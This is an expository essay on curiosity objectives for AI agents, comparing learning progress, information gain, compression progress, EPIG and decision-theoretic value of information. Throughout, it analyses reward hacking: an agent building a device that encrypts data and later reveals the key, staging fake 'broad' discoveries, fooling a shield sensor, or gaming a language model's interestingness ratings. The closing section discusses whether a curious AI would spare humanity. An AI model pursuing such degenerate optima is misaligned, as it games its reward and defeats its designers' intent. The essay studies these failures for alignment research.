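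Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, work out what learning progress omits. They show that always training on the task with the most expected progress is the best policy if three conditions hold:

- every task is equally important
- training on one task has no immediate effect on performance at the others
- training now does not change how much the agent can learn later

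Without these conditions, the value of training on a task m is

value = w(m) · (progress on m) + Σ w(m′) · (progress on other tasks m′) + (weighted progress that becomes possible later)

where w is the importance of each task. Ordinary learning progress keeps only the first term and sets every w to 1. Information gain makes a similar simplification when it gives every bit the same value. For the coins, the second and third terms are zero. For the law they could be large, but an agent that maximises its total information gain gets credit for them only in so far as the law helps it collect more bits.

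Pappalardo and colleagues address this by having a language model estimate the missing terms before training starts. The model draws a graph of which tasks help with which others, and the program favours progress on tasks that lead to something important. They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a game environment similar to Crafter. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents that trained this way towards a single goal reached the dungeon in 44% of attempts, compared with 2% for agents using learning progress alone, and placed a furnace in 79%, compared with 0%. For a skeleton-fighting goal, the method only sped up learning, and both kinds of agent finished at about the same level.

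Part of that gap comes from the set-up, in which only the target had any weight. Learning progress alone could therefore change how often an agent practised the target, but it never favoured one auxiliary goal over another. When all 256 goals mattered equally, agents using the method improved sooner, but their final results were little different. The exception was agents that could reuse what they had learned for one goal as a step towards another, whose average success rose from 25.5% to 31.3%. This suggests that learning progress is a decent guide when all the goals are worth learning, but a poor one when only a few are.

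One target was to hold at least 64 pieces of wood. The agents that succeeded had first practised on smaller amounts, and their final success rate was 17%, compared with zero for agents using learning progress alone. In the Crafter experiments, collecting several pieces of wood was a standard example of a boring task. It is trivial for an agent that only seeks variety, but useful practice for one that needs a lot of wood.

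### Does the trivia run out, or cost too much?

Defenders of information gain can answer that an agent has only a finite amount of trivia to learn if its prior has finite entropy. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses this fact in a proof about an agent, Inq, whose probability of exploring depends on its expected information gain and falls to zero over time.

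The agent leaves the wall of a million covered coins once it has uncovered the last one, because nothing is left there to learn. Until then, the coins count as information to gain. For an agent that gives equal probability to every pattern and every law, there are 1,000,010 bits to learn, and the law accounts for 10 of them, or 0.001%. The agent's interest doesn't fade as it would with repeated tosses of one coin, because the millionth cover hides as much as the first. At one coin per second, uncovering them all takes eleven and a half days. A larger wall would take longer, and random mazes or puzzles that take only computation might never run out.

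If the experiment takes one step, it gives 10 bits, while a coin gives at most 1, so even a short-sighted agent runs the experiment first and learns the law. But if the experiment takes 20 steps, it yields half a bit per step. An agent that values all steps equally and has only a million of them would then never run it, because it gains more information by uncovering a coin at every step.

Another answer is that trivia takes time to reach. Suppose the agent must choose permanently between the law, which it can learn immediately, and a wall that it has to walk to. Each step's reward counts 1% less than the previous step's. If the agent treats every pattern as a hypothesis, the wall is worth 100 discounted bits on arrival, and the agent prefers it to the law at any distance up to 229 steps. If the discount is only 0.1% per step, the limit is about 4,600 steps. Distance therefore protects the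 agent from some trivia, but greater capability, in the sense of longer planning, weakens that protection. This also holds for the agent that gives the patterns 1% of its prior, which prefers the law at a discount of 1% per step but will walk up to about 23,000 steps to the wall at 0.01%.

A threshold doesn't help for long either. Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp, an agent that mostly pursues ordinary reward but follows the KL agent's plan for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls towards zero over time, while the expected information gain from the wall doesn't fall as the agent waits, so the threshold eventually drops below it.

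The remaining defence is to choose a prior under which the agent expects to learn almost nothing from the wall. In the universal class, one such choice is the finite-entropy prior that gives a program of length K a weight of about 4^−K. Each of the 2^1,000,000 patterns then gets a weight of roughly 4^−1,000,000, so their total share is about 2^−1,000,000 and the agent ignores the coins. It would also ignore a street map of similar complexity. Even from finding a key hidden in one of 1,024 equally likely places, this agent would expect to learn only about 0.01 bits. An agent that gave those places equal probability would expect 10 bits, as many as from the law.

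## Does a more capable agent run out of things to learn?

An agent uncovering a wall of covered coins eventually runs out of coins, but a computer can generate new random mazes for as long as it has power. In such a maze, the agent may have to find out where the walls are, or it may have a full map and only need to work out the route. Greater capability, which in this section mostly means more computation, affects these two tasks very differently.

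### Hidden mazes and mapped mazes

Suppose an agent explores a maze on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, with exactly one route between any two cells. On a large grid, the number of such mazes grows by a factor of about 3.21 with each extra cell, so each cell adds log₂ 3.21, or about 1.68 bits. If all these mazes are equally likely and the agent treats each one as a separate hypothesis, exploring one completely yields about 1.68 million bits. That is 168,000 times as much as learning the law of heat conduction in the earlier example, and the next maze yields the same amount.

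Better inference doesn't reduce the information an agent can gain from each new maze, because nothing it already knows determines where the walls are. Moving faster only lets it finish sooner and start another maze. A prior with finite entropy limits the total gain, but that limit can be far more than the agent could collect in its lifetime.

More computation does help if the maze comes from a program. Most software makes random choices with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. With a 64-bit seed there are at most 2^64 possible mazes. An agent that knew the program and had unlimited computation would explore a few dozen cells, find the only seed that fits them and deduce every other wall, gaining about 64 bits in total. An agent that can't search the seeds has to explore all million cells, because to it the layout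 is effectively random.

Now suppose the agent has a complete map of a maze whose start connects to exactly one of 1,024 exits. An ideal Bayesian reasoner learns nothing by tracing the route, because the map already determines the exit. An agent that hasn't had time to trace the route might think every exit equally likely, and would then gain 10 bits by tracing it. But a program that marks each cell it reaches never has to explore a cell twice, so it can solve the maze in only a few million steps. Once an agent can solve the maze as fast as it reads the map, solving it adds no information, so a capable enough agent does run out of things to learn from mapped mazes.

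A more capable agent can still set itself harder puzzles, such as factoring a very large number or finding a distant digit of π. The answers follow from arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner such as KL-KSA has nothing to learn from them. But π has infinitely many digits, and an agent that can't yet compute a particular one expects to gain about 3.3 bits from finding it.

### What compression progress rewards

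An agent rewarded for compression progress seems to avoid this trivia, because it earns reward only when it finds a shorter description of its history. A random coin flip takes one bit to store, however many other flips the agent has seen, so the agent earns nothing from the wall. If only the length of the description counts, the agent earns a reward for the digits of π when it finds the short program that generates them, and almost nothing afterwards.

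Hidden mazes also stop giving reward. The grid has 1,998,000 places for an interior wall, so a naive record of one maze takes 1,998,000 bits. An agent that notices there is always exactly one route between any two cells can cut this to about 1.68 million, saving about 318,000 bits on every maze it has already stored. After that, each new maze takes about 1.68 million bits under both the old and the new compressor, so exploring it brings no reward.

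Schmidhuber describes two processes that run in parallel. One chooses actions and stores everything the agent observes. The other searches for a better compressor of the stored history, tests the old and new compressors on the same history, and rewards the first process with the number of bits saved. The reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. He argues that complete storage is realistic, estimating that half the capacity of the brain's synapses could record a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second.

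His paper gives two ways to measure the cost of a compressed history. The simpler one counts only the length of the program p that reproduces it. The other adds its running time:

cost = length of p + log₂(running time of p)

With this measure, halving the running time is worth as much as saving one bit.

Schmidhuber uses this drive to explain a wide range of behavior. Physicists choose experiments that may reveal new laws, and he thinks artists do something similar when they combine familiar things to reveal a shared regularity. A listener tires of a song after hearing it ten times in a row and dislikes one that sounds arbitrary, but enjoys one whose unfamiliar harmonies are quick to learn. He also attributes his own grin while learning to juggle to compression progress.

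These expectations depend on his explicit assumption that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help to predict the future. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm.

### An object that reveals its key

Schmidhuber presented the idea in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), covering the talk live, objected that creativity often does the opposite of reducing things to an essence, and gave a Jackson Pollock painting as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more serious problem in the questions afterwards.

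In *AI Alignment*, a talk transcript that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put online in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he told Schmidhuber that an information-gain agent would get the most reward by building a device that encrypts a stream of binary data and later gives the agent the key.

Encryption scrambles data using a secret number, the key, and the output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key. If a device encrypts a million 1s, the agent has to store a million random-looking bits. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace those bits with the key and a short instruction, which together take a few hundred bits. It has saved almost a million bits by learning a number that nobody will use again.

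Yudkowsky's wiki article *Unforeseen maximum* explains how a designer could miss this. The designer thinks of some options, finds that art and science score best among them, and concludes that the agent will do art and science. But the agent searches a larger set and finds an option that scores higher. That option is a degenerate optimum, behaviour that scores highest on an objective but lacks what the designer wanted.

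Yudkowsky doesn't prove that the device gives the maximum reward, but a short argument shows that it comes close. Suppose that only the length of the description counts, and that the compressor never uses more bits for new data than the raw data take up. Each bit the agent receives then adds at most one bit to the description, and the agent earns reward only by removing bits from it, so its lifetime reward can't exceed the number of bits it has received. At 100,000 bits per second, a device could send 99,744 encrypted bits and a 256-bit key every second, which would earn the agent about 99.7% of the maximum. A telescope or a microscope would earn it less, because much of what they record is either already predictable or noise.

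Whether this is fair to Schmidhuber depends on what he proposed. Yudkowsky recalls him offering compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI. The New Atlantis's brief report doesn't include that claim, and Schmidhuber writes in his paper that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems from outside, with curiosity as a help. For an agent with other goals, the device would be a distraction, but it could still be a serious one. The paper's example of combining the curiosity reward with the external reward is to add them, and 100,000 bits per second could easily outweigh an occasional reward for a finished task.

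The paper also considers an agent with no goal except curiosity, and describes the best possible planner for it. This planner has unlimited computation, but the compressor that determines its reward has ordinary limits. This combination is the most vulnerable to the objection, because the planner can work out that the device yields the most reward and the compressor can't break the cipher. Yudkowsky doesn't record a reply from Schmidhuber in either of his accounts.

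### What a seed is worth

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a similar objection that Steve Rayhawk made in 2009. A pseudorandom generator turns a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2n bits. The agent can't see any pattern, so it stores all 2n. Then it looks up the seed and replaces the sequence with the seed and the short program for the generator, which together take about n bits. This saves about n bits, and a longer seed would save more. Looks remarks that most people would find this very uninteresting.

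He then asks how the saving depends on what the agent counts against a program. If the agent ignores running time, the seed saves nothing. The agent can write a program, about as long as the seed, that stores roughly the first n bits of the sequence, tries every possible seed until one reproduces them, and then generates the rest.

If running time is counted by its logarithm, as in Schmidhuber's second measure, Looks estimates the gain at about log n. Trying every seed takes about n · 2^n steps, and the logarithm of that is n + log₂ n. He compares this with a value of about n when the agent has the seed.

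This count appears to leave out the stored part of the sequence. The search program needs about n bits of the sequence, because a shorter piece would fit many seeds. Under Schmidhuber's formula, the total without the seed is then about 2n + log₂ n bits, which is no better than storing the whole sequence, and learning the seed saves about n bits after all. The table gives the figures for n = 1,000,000, leaving out the few bits needed for the generator.

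| How the agent counts cost | Cost without the seed | Cost with the seed | Gain from learning the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, and the agent can't search seeds | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Length plus log of running time, as Looks counts it | 1,000,020 | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Length plus log of running time, with the stored bits included | 2,000,020 | 1,000,020 | 1,000,000 |
| Length only, with running time free | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

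A logarithmic penalty on running time protects the agent better when the sequence is much longer than the seed. For a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed, the search program would count as fewer than 600 bits with the penalty included, so learning the seed would save only about 256 bits. But this calculation counts a program that the agent could never finish running. Schmidhuber's scheme tests each compressor on the history, so a real agent would store the full million bits until it learned the seed, and learning it would save nearly a million bits.

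Looks acknowledges that compression progress is meant for agents that can't search every seed. He suggests weighting data by importance, which changes the objective.

### Faster computers and longer keys

An agent with unlimited computation would avoid the failure, because it could try every key and would never need anyone to reveal one. No physical agent can do this. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^59 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

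An agent that became 1,000 times faster could keep the cipher just as hard to break by adding 10 bits to the key, because each extra bit doubles the search. If it could also take in 1,000 times as much data per second, the device would give it 1,000 times as much reward. So at every finite level of capability, becoming more capable can make the device more attractive, even though it would be worthless to an agent with unlimited computation.

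A more capable agent is also more likely to be able to build the device. Yudkowsky warns that a bad option like this may not appear during development, when the agent has fewer options.

The argument assumes that good ciphers and pseudorandom generators exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it.

The reward also depends on what counts as the old compressor. Schmidhuber's scheme compares the old and new compressors on a history that already includes the key. If the old compressor is a neural network that learned only from earlier data, it can't use the new key, so each key brings a new reward. But if the old compressor already contains a routine that looks for keys in the history and tries them, it can shrink the stream without being improved, and the agent gets no reward.

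The agent could get around this by using a weaker cipher. Suppose it encrypts each block with a key short enough to crack in an hour of searching, then destroys the key. The key is no longer in the history, so a compressor that has to work quickly can't find it, but a new compressor that stores the cracked key compresses the block much better. The agent has set itself a puzzle of the right difficulty, and it can use a longer key for the next one when it has a faster computer.

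Compression progress and information gain therefore fail on different kinds of trivia. The table compares an ideal information-gain agent, which counts every maze and every key as a hypothesis, with a computationally limited agent rewarded for compression progress.

| Source | Ideal information-gain agent | Limited compression-progress agent |
|---|---|---|
| A new hidden maze of a million cells, after learning how such mazes work | 1.68 million bits | 0 |
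| A million encrypted 1s, followed by a new 256-bit key | 256 bits | almost 1 million bits |

The ideal agent works out the key from the encrypted stream, so it gains no more information from the device than from 256 covered coins. The limited agent gains almost 4,000 times as much from the device.

### Does past progress predict more?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) consider how an agent could tell in advance that an object is worth studying further. They treat compression as a search through models of increasing complexity. Most of the time, a more complex model doesn't shorten the total description, because the model itself takes as many extra bits to describe as it removes from the data. Occasionally a model captures real structure, and the total description gets shorter.

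They prove that, for two standard priors over possible data, the chance of another such drop depends mainly on how long the search has gone without one. If the last drop came at model complexity m and the search has reached complexity t, then

probability of a further drop ≈ 2^−(t − m)

up to a factor that grows as a power of the length of the data. Because of that factor, the estimate is useful only when t − m is large compared with the logarithm of the length. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter. Many practical methods instead favour tasks on which recent progress was largest.

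Expected progress depends heavily on the prior. The length prior weights data only by their length, while the algorithmic prior favours data that short programs can produce. Suppose the current description is 100 bits longer than the complexity the search has reached. A further drop is then about 99 times as likely under the algorithmic prior. If a drop exists, the expected total saving is about 50 bits under the algorithmic prior and 2 bits under the length prior, so the expected progress is about 2,475 times as large under the algorithmic prior. The speed prior, which penalizes long running times, predicts almost no further progress.

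The theory measures running time with the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of its running times are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran small programs in three simple systems, each able in principle to carry out any computation. They tried about 120 million sets of rules for rewriting strings, 34 million starting patterns of a cellular automaton, and 2.3 billion programs in a minimal programming language, allowing up to 100,000 steps each. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. Results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for the cellular automaton.

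This is reasonable evidence that recent progress is a useful sign, at least for the outputs of very short programs. An agent's record of the world may behave differently. In an earlier version of the work (*Position*), Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call the predictive value of past progress "highly sensitive to the underlying distribution of objects".

The later paper's main argument doesn't address the encryption objection, and its results don't answer it. For any agent that can't break the cipher, a key that decrypts a stored stream is interesting in context, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber define it, because it lets the agent compress data it has already stored. A device that revealed a key a second ago also has the best possible record of recent progress. Such objects might be rare under their priors, but that doesn't stop an agent from building them deliberately.

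Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the objection that they ignore what an object is about. They reply that a mature agent would find out which kinds of data it can usually learn from, and so have a better prior. Such an agent would conclude, correctly, that it can always learn more from the device. Better prediction can't help, because the agent's prediction is already right and the fault is in what it is rewarded for.

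They also suggest that past progress would be a better guide in worlds with regularities at many levels, such as living things, the weather or the Mandelbrot set, where each discovery uncovers new puzzles. The January version calls for researchers to engineer artificial environments with this property. An agent could crudely imitate such an environment by encrypting many blocks of 1s under longer and longer keys. As its computing power grew, it could crack longer keys by search and keep shortening its description of the data, but every block would decrypt to more 1s.

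## Can the objective be changed so that curiosity tracks understanding?

Most proposals for changing the objective reward the agent only for information relevant to something specific, such as a set of predictions, a decision or a valued kind of data. Each excludes some trivia but has its own degenerate optimum.

### Information about chosen predictions

A common method of active learning, in which a program chooses the data that people label for it, scores each candidate input x by BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement:

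BALD(x) = H(θ) − E_y[ H(θ | x, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the label the program would receive. BALD is the same quantity as expected information gain, so a program that maximises it is an information-gain agent whose only action is to ask for a label.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Someone wants to predict an unknown curve between 0 and 1, and the model assumes that only nearby points on the curve have similar values. The program takes M noisy measurements at the points M, 2M and so on up to M². Each measurement yields about half a bit about the curve, so with M = 10 the program gains about 5 bits, almost none of them about the curve between 0 and 1. As M grows, the total gain goes to infinity while the gain about the curve between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

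Their alternative is expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

EPIG(x) = E_{x*, y}[ H(y* | x*) − H(y* | x*, x, y) ]

The input x* comes from a target distribution, which represents the cases someone wants to predict, and y* is its label. EPIG is the average amount by which learning y would reduce uncertainty about y*. If the labels are related only through the parameters, EPIG equals BALD minus the average information y would still give about the parameters once y* is known. For a single target, Young derived this same difference as the value of an observation.

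Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, trace the idea, though not the name, to a 1992 proposal by the physicist David MacKay. They also explain why BALD favours irrelevant data. A model is usually least certain about inputs far from anything it has seen, and in their one-dimensional example the BALD score is highest infinitely far away. A larger pool of candidates contains more extreme inputs, so it can lead the program to choose less useful data.

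The 2023 experiments support this. In the first, the program sorted points on a plane into two classes and could request 50 labels from a pool of 100,000 unlabelled points. Over 100 repeats, BALD did much worse than picking points at random, while EPIG performed well despite the large pool. On three standard datasets (telescope readings, satellite images and spoken vowels), with 300 labels and two kinds of model, EPIG was clearly better than BALD in some cases and about equal in others.

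In the most telling test, the program had to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal proportions, so about 80% of the images were irrelevant. EPIG's advantage over BALD was larger here than in two versions of the task where every digit mattered. EPIG still performed strongly when the program drew its target inputs from the mixed pool. This suggests that a rough target can be enough, though a pool of digit images is already a strong hint about what the experimenters wanted. These programs also chose which images to have labelled from a fixed pool, which is much easier than exploring a world.

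The wall of a million covered coins shows what EPIG would change for a curious agent. Suppose that beside the wall is an experiment that reveals which of 1,024 laws governs heat conduction in a new material. The law determines the answers to all 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the material, and the agent initially considers yes and no equally likely for each.

| Objective | One coin | The experiment | Experiment compared with one coin |
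|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information gain, every pattern a hypothesis | 1 bit | 10 bits | 10 times |
| EPIG, target: the heat questions only | 0 | 1 bit | coins are worthless |
| EPIG, target: the heat questions and one question per coin, all equally likely | 0.000001 bits | 0.001 bits | 1,000 times |

In the last row, the target distribution is almost entirely trivia, but the experiment's relative value still rises a lot because the agent gets credit for the law once for every question it answers. The wall as a whole is still worth about 1,000 times as much as the law, so an agent with this target would run the experiment and then uncover all the coins.

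EPIG also gives agents with identical predictions about a coin the same score for a toss, because it depends only on their joint predictions for y and y*. The amount of information they expect from the toss can differ, and better inference could not fix that. For a fair coin the EPIG score is zero, because one toss carries no information about another. An agent that wrongly spreads 1% of its prior over every possible history of a static-filled screen would also score zero for watching it, as long as its targets were other frames. For a coin of unknown bias, the first toss still yields about 0.08 bits about the next one, which seems right.

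However, EPIG can undervalue observations that are useful mainly in combination with later ones. *When, Where, How* (2026), which applies EPIG to pretrained models for tabular data, points out that the gain is zero exactly when no possible label of x would change the target prediction. Suppose the target depends on whether two hidden bits match. Learning either bit alone leaves the prediction at 50%, so each scores zero, even though learning both would determine the target. *ALINE* (2025) sums the gain over a whole sequence of queries, so it does count the value of learning both bits. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) makes the related criticism that EPIG ignores how an observation helps the model learn its hyperparameters, the settings that govern how it generalises.

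Other work changes the target of the score. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) directs it at the effects of treatments. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) derives a version in which each outcome has a chosen weight, so a rare but serious outcome can count for more than a common, harmless one. A person still has to supply the target or the weights.

With a fixed target, the degenerate optimum resembles cramming. The agent learns the answers that come up most often in the target distribution, whether or not they are related. A target that the agent can influence is more dangerous. Suppose the target is whatever the agent will observe later. The agent can toss a coin, cover it without looking, and build a screen that will show the result a million times. Uncovering the coin then yields 1 bit about each of the million observations, as much per observation as a law of nature would.

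### A target fixed in advance

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, a tutorial by Xiuyuan Lu, Benjamin Van Roy and colleagues, describes a "curse of curiosity". Fully identifying a complex environment may take infinitely many bits, so an agent that gathers information indiscriminately can spend its whole life on irrelevant details. The tutorial's remedy is to have the agent try to learn a learning target, χ, instead of the whole environment.

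A good target has to meet two conditions. It should take a modest number of bits to learn, and an agent that knows it should be able to act almost as well as possible. The tutorial measures the second condition by regret, which is the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible policy, and proves that

regret over T steps ≤ √( I(χ ; environment) · (Γ₁ + … + Γ_T) ) + regret of a policy that already knows χ

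Γ, the information ratio, is the square of the reward the agent expects to miss at a step, divided by the information about χ it gains per step. The bound assumes that the agent's uncertainty about χ never grows on average. A more detailed target increases the first term, because there is more to learn, and decreases the second.

Suppose an agent can choose among a million actions, any of which might be the best. Finding the best one takes about 20 bits of information. If one action in 100 is good enough, and the agent looks for the first good-enough action on the list instead, it needs at most about 8 bits by the tutorial's formula, however long the list is. This works only if good-enough actions are reasonably common. If only one action gives any reward, the agent can't do better than trying them all.

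In another of the tutorial's examples, an agent has to pass up small known rewards to find out whether a larger one lies at the end of the path. Everything else is known, so the agent has only 1 bit to learn. With 10 steps per attempt and 1,000 attempts, the bound limits the regret to about 112 points out of a possible 1,000. An agent whose target is that bit would ignore any number of covered coins along the way.

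Lu and colleagues also distinguish the information an agent seeks from the information it stores. Suppose an agent wants to know which of two coins lands heads more often, and stores only its current odds, which are even. When the first coin lands heads, the agent can't tell how far to shift the odds, because the right shift after ten tosses is much larger than after ten thousand. Even an agent with a narrow target therefore needs to remember more than its current beliefs about that target.

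Giving the agent a learning target doesn't by itself exclude trivia. *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (2022) notes that the environment is one possible target, and choosing that target brings back the ordinary information-gain agent. With a narrower target, the degenerate optimum is to take the shortest route to the answer. If the target is which of the 1,024 laws is true, an agent that reads the law's number off a label has learned all 10 bits, even if it can't use the law to predict anything.

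A fixed target also rules out discoveries nobody anticipated. A designer in 1890 could have made the behaviour of cathode rays a target, but not X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895 while experimenting with cathode rays.

### Information as a means

The tutorial recalls a remark that Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, made in 1966. If losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either event carries the same amount of information. Only one of them would change what you do next. Decision theory accordingly values information by the decisions it improves:

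value of o = E_o[ max_d E(U | d, o) ] − max_d E(U | d)

where d is a decision, U is the payoff, and o is an observation made before deciding. The first term is the expected payoff of someone who will see o and then choose. The second is the expected payoff of someone who has to choose now.

Suppose an engineer has two designs for a heat shield made of the new material, and only one will work. The first works under 512 of the 1,024 laws and the second under the other 512. A working shield is worth 100 points and a failed one nothing. The engineer expects 50 points without the experiment and 100 with it, so the experiment is worth 50 points. Observing the coins is worth nothing, because the engineer would choose the same design and expect the same number of points however they landed.

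Trivia has no value here, but for a different reason from noise. The agent may be right that it can learn the coins, and its prior may give them a million bits, but the coins don't affect which shield it should choose. Most of the information about the law is also irrelevant to this decision. An instrument that revealed only which half of the list contained the true law would yield 1 bit instead of 10, but it would be worth the same 50 points. If the same design were best under every law, the experiment would be worth nothing.

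EPIG is a special case of valuing an observation by how much it improves a decision. If the decision is what probability to give each possible answer to a target question, and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the value of an observation is exactly its predictive information gain. Most real decisions differ mainly in that some errors matter far more than others, which is also why *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* uses weights.

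Of the repairs, this one benefits most clearly from greater capability. A better planner can see that knowing some physics now will improve many later decisions, so it has a reason to learn general things early. An information-gain agent that plans further ahead, by contrast, may only become willing to walk further to a wall of coins. The better planner still has to foresee the decisions, at least roughly, so it would probably spend too little time on research whose uses nobody can foresee.

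The designer also has to supply the goal, and the agent's curiosity can be no better than that goal. If the engineer's 100 points depend on a sensor that reports whether the shield held, learning how to fool the sensor may earn more points than learning the law. This is the degenerate optimum, and it comes from the goal rather than from curiosity. Curiosity of this kind tracks understanding only to the extent that understanding raises the agent's score.

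### Weights on the data

Looks proposed a repair for compression progress in 2010, in response to the pseudorandom-seed objection. He suggested giving zero value to progress on the pseudorandom sequence, and positive value to progress on such things as the knowledge in books or images of human faces. In symbols, with the history divided into parts,

reward = Σ_i w_i · (bits saved on part i)

where w_i is the importance of part i. He conceded that this is less elegant than the original principle, but thought it might be more practical. He also thought it a better description of people, who care about faces and relationships before they know how much pattern there is to find in them. On his account even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience.

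The weights need to be very uneven. The encryption device described earlier could earn the agent nearly 100,000 bits per second, and would still earn about 100 with a weight of one thousandth. A reader who takes in four words a second receives about 200 bits per second, at 8 bits per character, and only part of that could become compression progress. Even weighting random-looking data at one thousandth would therefore leave the device competitive with books.

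If some data have a weight of exactly zero, the agent can only gain from trivia in the data that do carry weight. Suppose images of faces carry weight, and a program draws realistic faces from secret 256-bit seeds and reveals each seed afterwards. If a picture takes 100,000 bits to store and the agent can't work out the seed itself, learning the seed saves more than 99,000 bits. The agent would fill its history with portraits of people who don't exist and learn almost nothing about human beings. A designer could give weight only to photographs of real people, but every such fix requires another judgement about what the agent should care about.

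### Borrowed judgement

A designer who can't write down the weights might take them from people. OMNI did this by asking a language model which tasks a person would find interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the method works in practice but doubt that an agent can make much progress with it, for three reasons.

A language model estimates what a person would want to learn next, but people and current AI systems have different architectures and start from different knowledge, so what teaches a person something may teach a machine nothing, or the other way round. A small example is the Crafter experiment with synonyms, in which the language model dismissed wordings that the agent still had to learn. Language models also have no special access to what they themselves are about to learn, so they judge data as an outsider would even when they are the learner. In subjects that people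 have not yet explored, human writing may offer no way to tell a promising line of work from a dead end. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that general intelligences might eventually converge on a shared idea of what is interesting, but they see no reason to assume that today's models are close to it.

These are good reasons not to use human judgement to predict what an agent can learn, but they matter less if human judgement is used to decide what is important. An agent can measure its own learning progress, but that won't show that heat conduction matters more than coins. OMNI already divided the work roughly this way. These reasons would matter more for a system meant to find things that people don't yet know are important.

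Another option is to leave the judgement to other agents. One version, proposed by Lehman and Stanley in 2012, rewards "impressiveness", the visible sign that a result was hard to reach. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that a population of agents still has to estimate where future progress lies, so this only spreads the problem across more agents. Trivial results could also easily count as impressive, since factoring a very large number is hard and the answer proves the effort that went into it.

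Human interest isn't the same as understanding either, since people also enjoy gossip and books of records. The degenerate optimum depends on how the designer uses the language model's judgments of what is interesting. In OMNI, agents had no influence on those judgments. An agent rewarded for favorable judgments, and free to propose its own tasks, would do best by finding descriptions that the model rates highly, whether or not they describe anything worth doing.

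### Is understanding a shorter description of everything else?

The remaining proposal is meant to avoid human judgement altogether by rewarding the agent for anything that shortens its description of much of its other knowledge. The idea that understanding is in many respects a form of compression goes back to Leibniz, as Looks notes. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's notion of an object that is interesting in context is similar.

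That notion alone doesn't exclude the encryption key, but the key lacks breadth. To reward breadth, a designer could sort the agent's history into 1,000 subjects and count at most 100 saved bits in each. Finding the key to a million encrypted 1s would then add at most 100 bits to the reward, because all the savings fall within one subject. Finding a law that helped with 20 subjects could add 2,000.

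However, a trivial discovery can also score as broad. Suppose the agent builds a device that copies its notes on all 1,000 subjects and encrypts the copies with a single key that the agent doesn't know. The copies look random, so the agent has to store them in full. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace each copy with a short instruction for finding and encrypting the original. This saves at least 100 bits in every subject, so the agent earns the maximum of 100,000, more than it would for discovering gravity. It can then repeat the trick with a new key.

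The key does not count as understanding, and the reason seems to be that it connects the agent's notes only because the agent arranged for it to. Its arbitrariness is not the problem, since alphabetical order is arbitrary too, and someone who learns it understands something about every dictionary, index and telephone directory. Those were in alphabetical order before the learner came along. A law of nature also helps with cases that nobody prepared. A short description is good evidence of understanding when the learner had no hand in making the data, and poor evidence otherwise.

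That again suggests judging information by whether it improves predictions, specifically predictions over a target distribution that the agent can't influence. The key doesn't help predict tomorrow's tides. This test combines breadth with EPIG, so the designer again has to specify which predictions count.

### Who has to choose?

A designer might hope to avoid the choice with a neutral target, such as every event in the universe, weighted equally. This would help somewhat. Noise would earn no reward, and laws would outrank single facts because they apply to so many events, just as the experiment outranked any one coin.

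But "equal weight" has no single meaning. Weighting by volume would put almost all the weight on the nearly empty space between galaxies, so the agent should study thin gas before medicine. Weighting by sentences in books would favor human concerns, including gossip. Neither gives much weight to particular facts that matter, such as which patient has an allergy. Information theory can measure how much an observation helps answer a set of questions, but the designer has to choose the questions.

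EPIG, learning targets, the value of information and weighted compression progress therefore all require someone to specify what is worth knowing, whether as a distribution, a target, a payoff or a list of weights. Borrowed judgement also requires this, but the specification comes from what people have already written. Rewarding broad compression requires the least specification, because it can favour general laws before anyone has named them, but someone must still divide knowledge into subjects and specify which connections the agent may not manufacture.

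## Would a very capable curious AI keep what people value?

In July 2023 Elon Musk introduced an AI company, xAI, and said it would train a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to be good for people because he thought humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). NBC San Diego reported that he preferred curiosity to programming morality into the AI, because someone would then have to decide whose morality to use. But the designer of a curious AI still has to make a similar choice by specifying what is worth knowing.

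### The case for it

An AI that wants to understand the universe needs things to observe, and it learns most from what it can't yet predict. Living things and societies are much harder to predict than rocks. Musk said in 2023 that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together (Fortune, 2023).

He gave the fullest version of the argument in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He said that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain a tiny number of extra robots but lose "the information associated with humanity". Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI with solar panels all around the Sun would lose almost no energy by leaving Earth alone.

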